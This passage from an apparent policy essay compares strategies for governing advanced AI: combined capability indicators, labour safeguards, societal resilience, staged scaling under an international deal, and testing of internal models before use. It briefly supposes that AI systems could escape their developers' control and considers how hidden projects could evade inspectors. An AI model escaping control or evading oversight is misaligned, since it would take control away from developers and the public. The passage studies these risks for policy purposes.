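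Keeping the evidence for each policy separate limits the damage from a bad measurement. If METR's time horizon overstated what AI can do in real jobs, a government might tighten security too early, but it would not start paying benefits to workers who still had jobs. A minister who doubts that AGI is possible can support most of the programme, since none of it depends on a declaration that AGI has arrived.

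Security policy still depends on flawed capability tests. Sarma and colleagues would reduce this dependence by combining several imperfect signals, including time horizons, private benchmarks and researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them. Suppose three indicators have independent errors, and each misses a dangerous change 30% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time.

| Rule | Chance of missing the change | Chance of a false alarm |
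|---|---|---|
| Act on one chosen indicator | 30% | 10% |
| Act if any of the three gives a warning | 3% | 27% |
| Act if at least two give a warning | 22% | 3% |

A government could order extra monitoring after any warning and reserve expensive measures for when two indicators agree. Using several indicators helps less if their errors are related. For example, three indicators built from the same software benchmarks would tend to miss the same things.

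The problem in labour policy is delay. Suppose a government decides to help displaced workers once AI has displaced 1% of the workforce. The statistics arrive 3 months late, legislators take 6 months to pass a law, and the benefits agency takes 9 months to build a payment system. If displacement doubles every 6 months, it reaches 8% before anyone is paid. If the law and the payment system were ready in advance, only the statistical delay would remain, and payments would begin at about 1.4%.

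Governments therefore have to set up protections, such as emergency benefits and retraining funds, before they see the shock, but they can wait for evidence before spending most of the money. Maintaining an unused payment system costs far less than the benefits it would pay out. Sarma and colleagues admit that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some forecasters expect, much of this preparation may come too late, and they warn that annual assessments would be too slow.

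### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who would leave things as they are. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

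A resilient society can absorb a shock and recover, whatever caused it. Backups help a hospital recover its records whether it lost them to a criminal using an AI agent, a criminal without one or a burst pipe. They are useful even if AI progress stalls, so planners can fund them without knowing where any threshold lies. Officials can also measure resilience directly by switching off a hospital's computers in a drill and timing how long staff take to restore its records. This is far easier than finding out whether a model could help someone attack the hospital.

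The approach fits the uneven progress of 2026. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If most organisations have to redesign open-ended work before AI has much effect, they will have some years to adapt.

Some of AI's harms can spread quickly even when its benefits spread slowly, because attackers don't have to redesign anything to use a new model. A criminal gang can adopt one in an afternoon, while the hospital it attacks waits for next year's budget.

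Some harms may also be too large for defences to contain. An epidemic shrinks if each case leads to fewer than one new infection on average. Suppose ventilation, masks and rapid testing prevent 70% of infections. If each patient would otherwise have infected 3 people, these defences reduce the figure to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. With an engineered pathogen that would have spread to 8 people per patient, they reduce it to 2.4, so the outbreak keeps growing, though more slowly, which allows more time for a vaccine.

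Resilience helps least when the institutions meant to respond are themselves the target, for example if a small group uses AI to seize power. It also does little about AI research inside a company, where systems could escape their developers' control before any shock reached outside institutions. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, mobilising institutions helped in almost every scenario but was rarely decisive, which is a good reason to fund resilience first but not to fund it exclusively.

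Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. Anyone who gives superintelligence a substantial chance of arriving within a few years needs a way to prevent the worst harms as well as to recover from the others.

### Advancing in stages

*AI 2040: Plan A* relies on prevention. Its strategy for scaling capabilities is part of the international deal that Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend, under which open research would let governments see what developers are doing and enforce limits.

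In a staged plan, developers stop at an agreed level and continue only once they meet the conditions for the next one. Pachocki's limits would work this way too. The burden of proof falls on the developers, as it does under a precautionary default.

Advancing in stages also limits the harm from not knowing where the threshold is. Suppose developers will eventually increase effective compute about a thousandfold, and safeguards will fail at some unknown point along the way. Tenfold increases would take only three steps, but developers could pass the threshold by a factor of almost ten before pausing to study the results. Doubling each time would limit the overshoot to a factor of two but require ten steps. With six months of study after each step, the first plan takes a year and a half and the second takes five years.

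Neither a company nor a country can wait five years while its rivals carry on, so this approach, unlike the other three, depends on an international agreement. It also assumes that a model slightly past the threshold causes trouble that people notice and can reverse. If the first sign of danger is a catastrophe, taking small steps will delay it but not prevent it.

Even a signed agreement could fail if inspectors missed a hidden project. If that project had 1% of the computing power that the current stage requires, and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, it would reach that stage in about four years. *Plan A* gives everyone access to AI research, which makes cheating easier to detect but would also give the hidden project many of these improvements.

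The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes it, but it is a much smaller step than letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time for negotiations. If those failed because China was determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. Without such a fallback, a staged plan gives a government little guidance if it has no partner.

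### One decision, four approaches

Regulators already have to consider when outsiders should test a new model before its developer uses it internally. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 notes in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. A rule requiring tests only before public release would not yet have applied to any of them.

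For this decision, a short wait after every training run that beats the last tested model seems the best starting point. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, which roughly fits the 14 days Anthropic has already accepted, and a false alarm sets the company back only a few days. The other approaches would use different evidence and lead to action at different times.

| Approach | What officials would watch | When they would require testing | How it could fail |
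|---|---|---|---|
| Pace rule | The gain in capability since the last tested model | During the wait after a company trains a stronger model | The company hides the gain or uses a measure that misses it |
| Matched evidence | Security tests and real attacks | When new abilities give attackers an advantage over defenders | The first clear evidence comes from a model already in internal use |
| Resilience | How quickly hospitals, banks and public agencies recover in drills | When theft or failure of the model could cause more damage than they can absorb | The harm spreads faster than it did in any drill |
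| Planned stages | Whether developers in every participating country have met the current conditions | Before anyone moves to the next stage | A country withdraws, or inspectors miss a hidden project |
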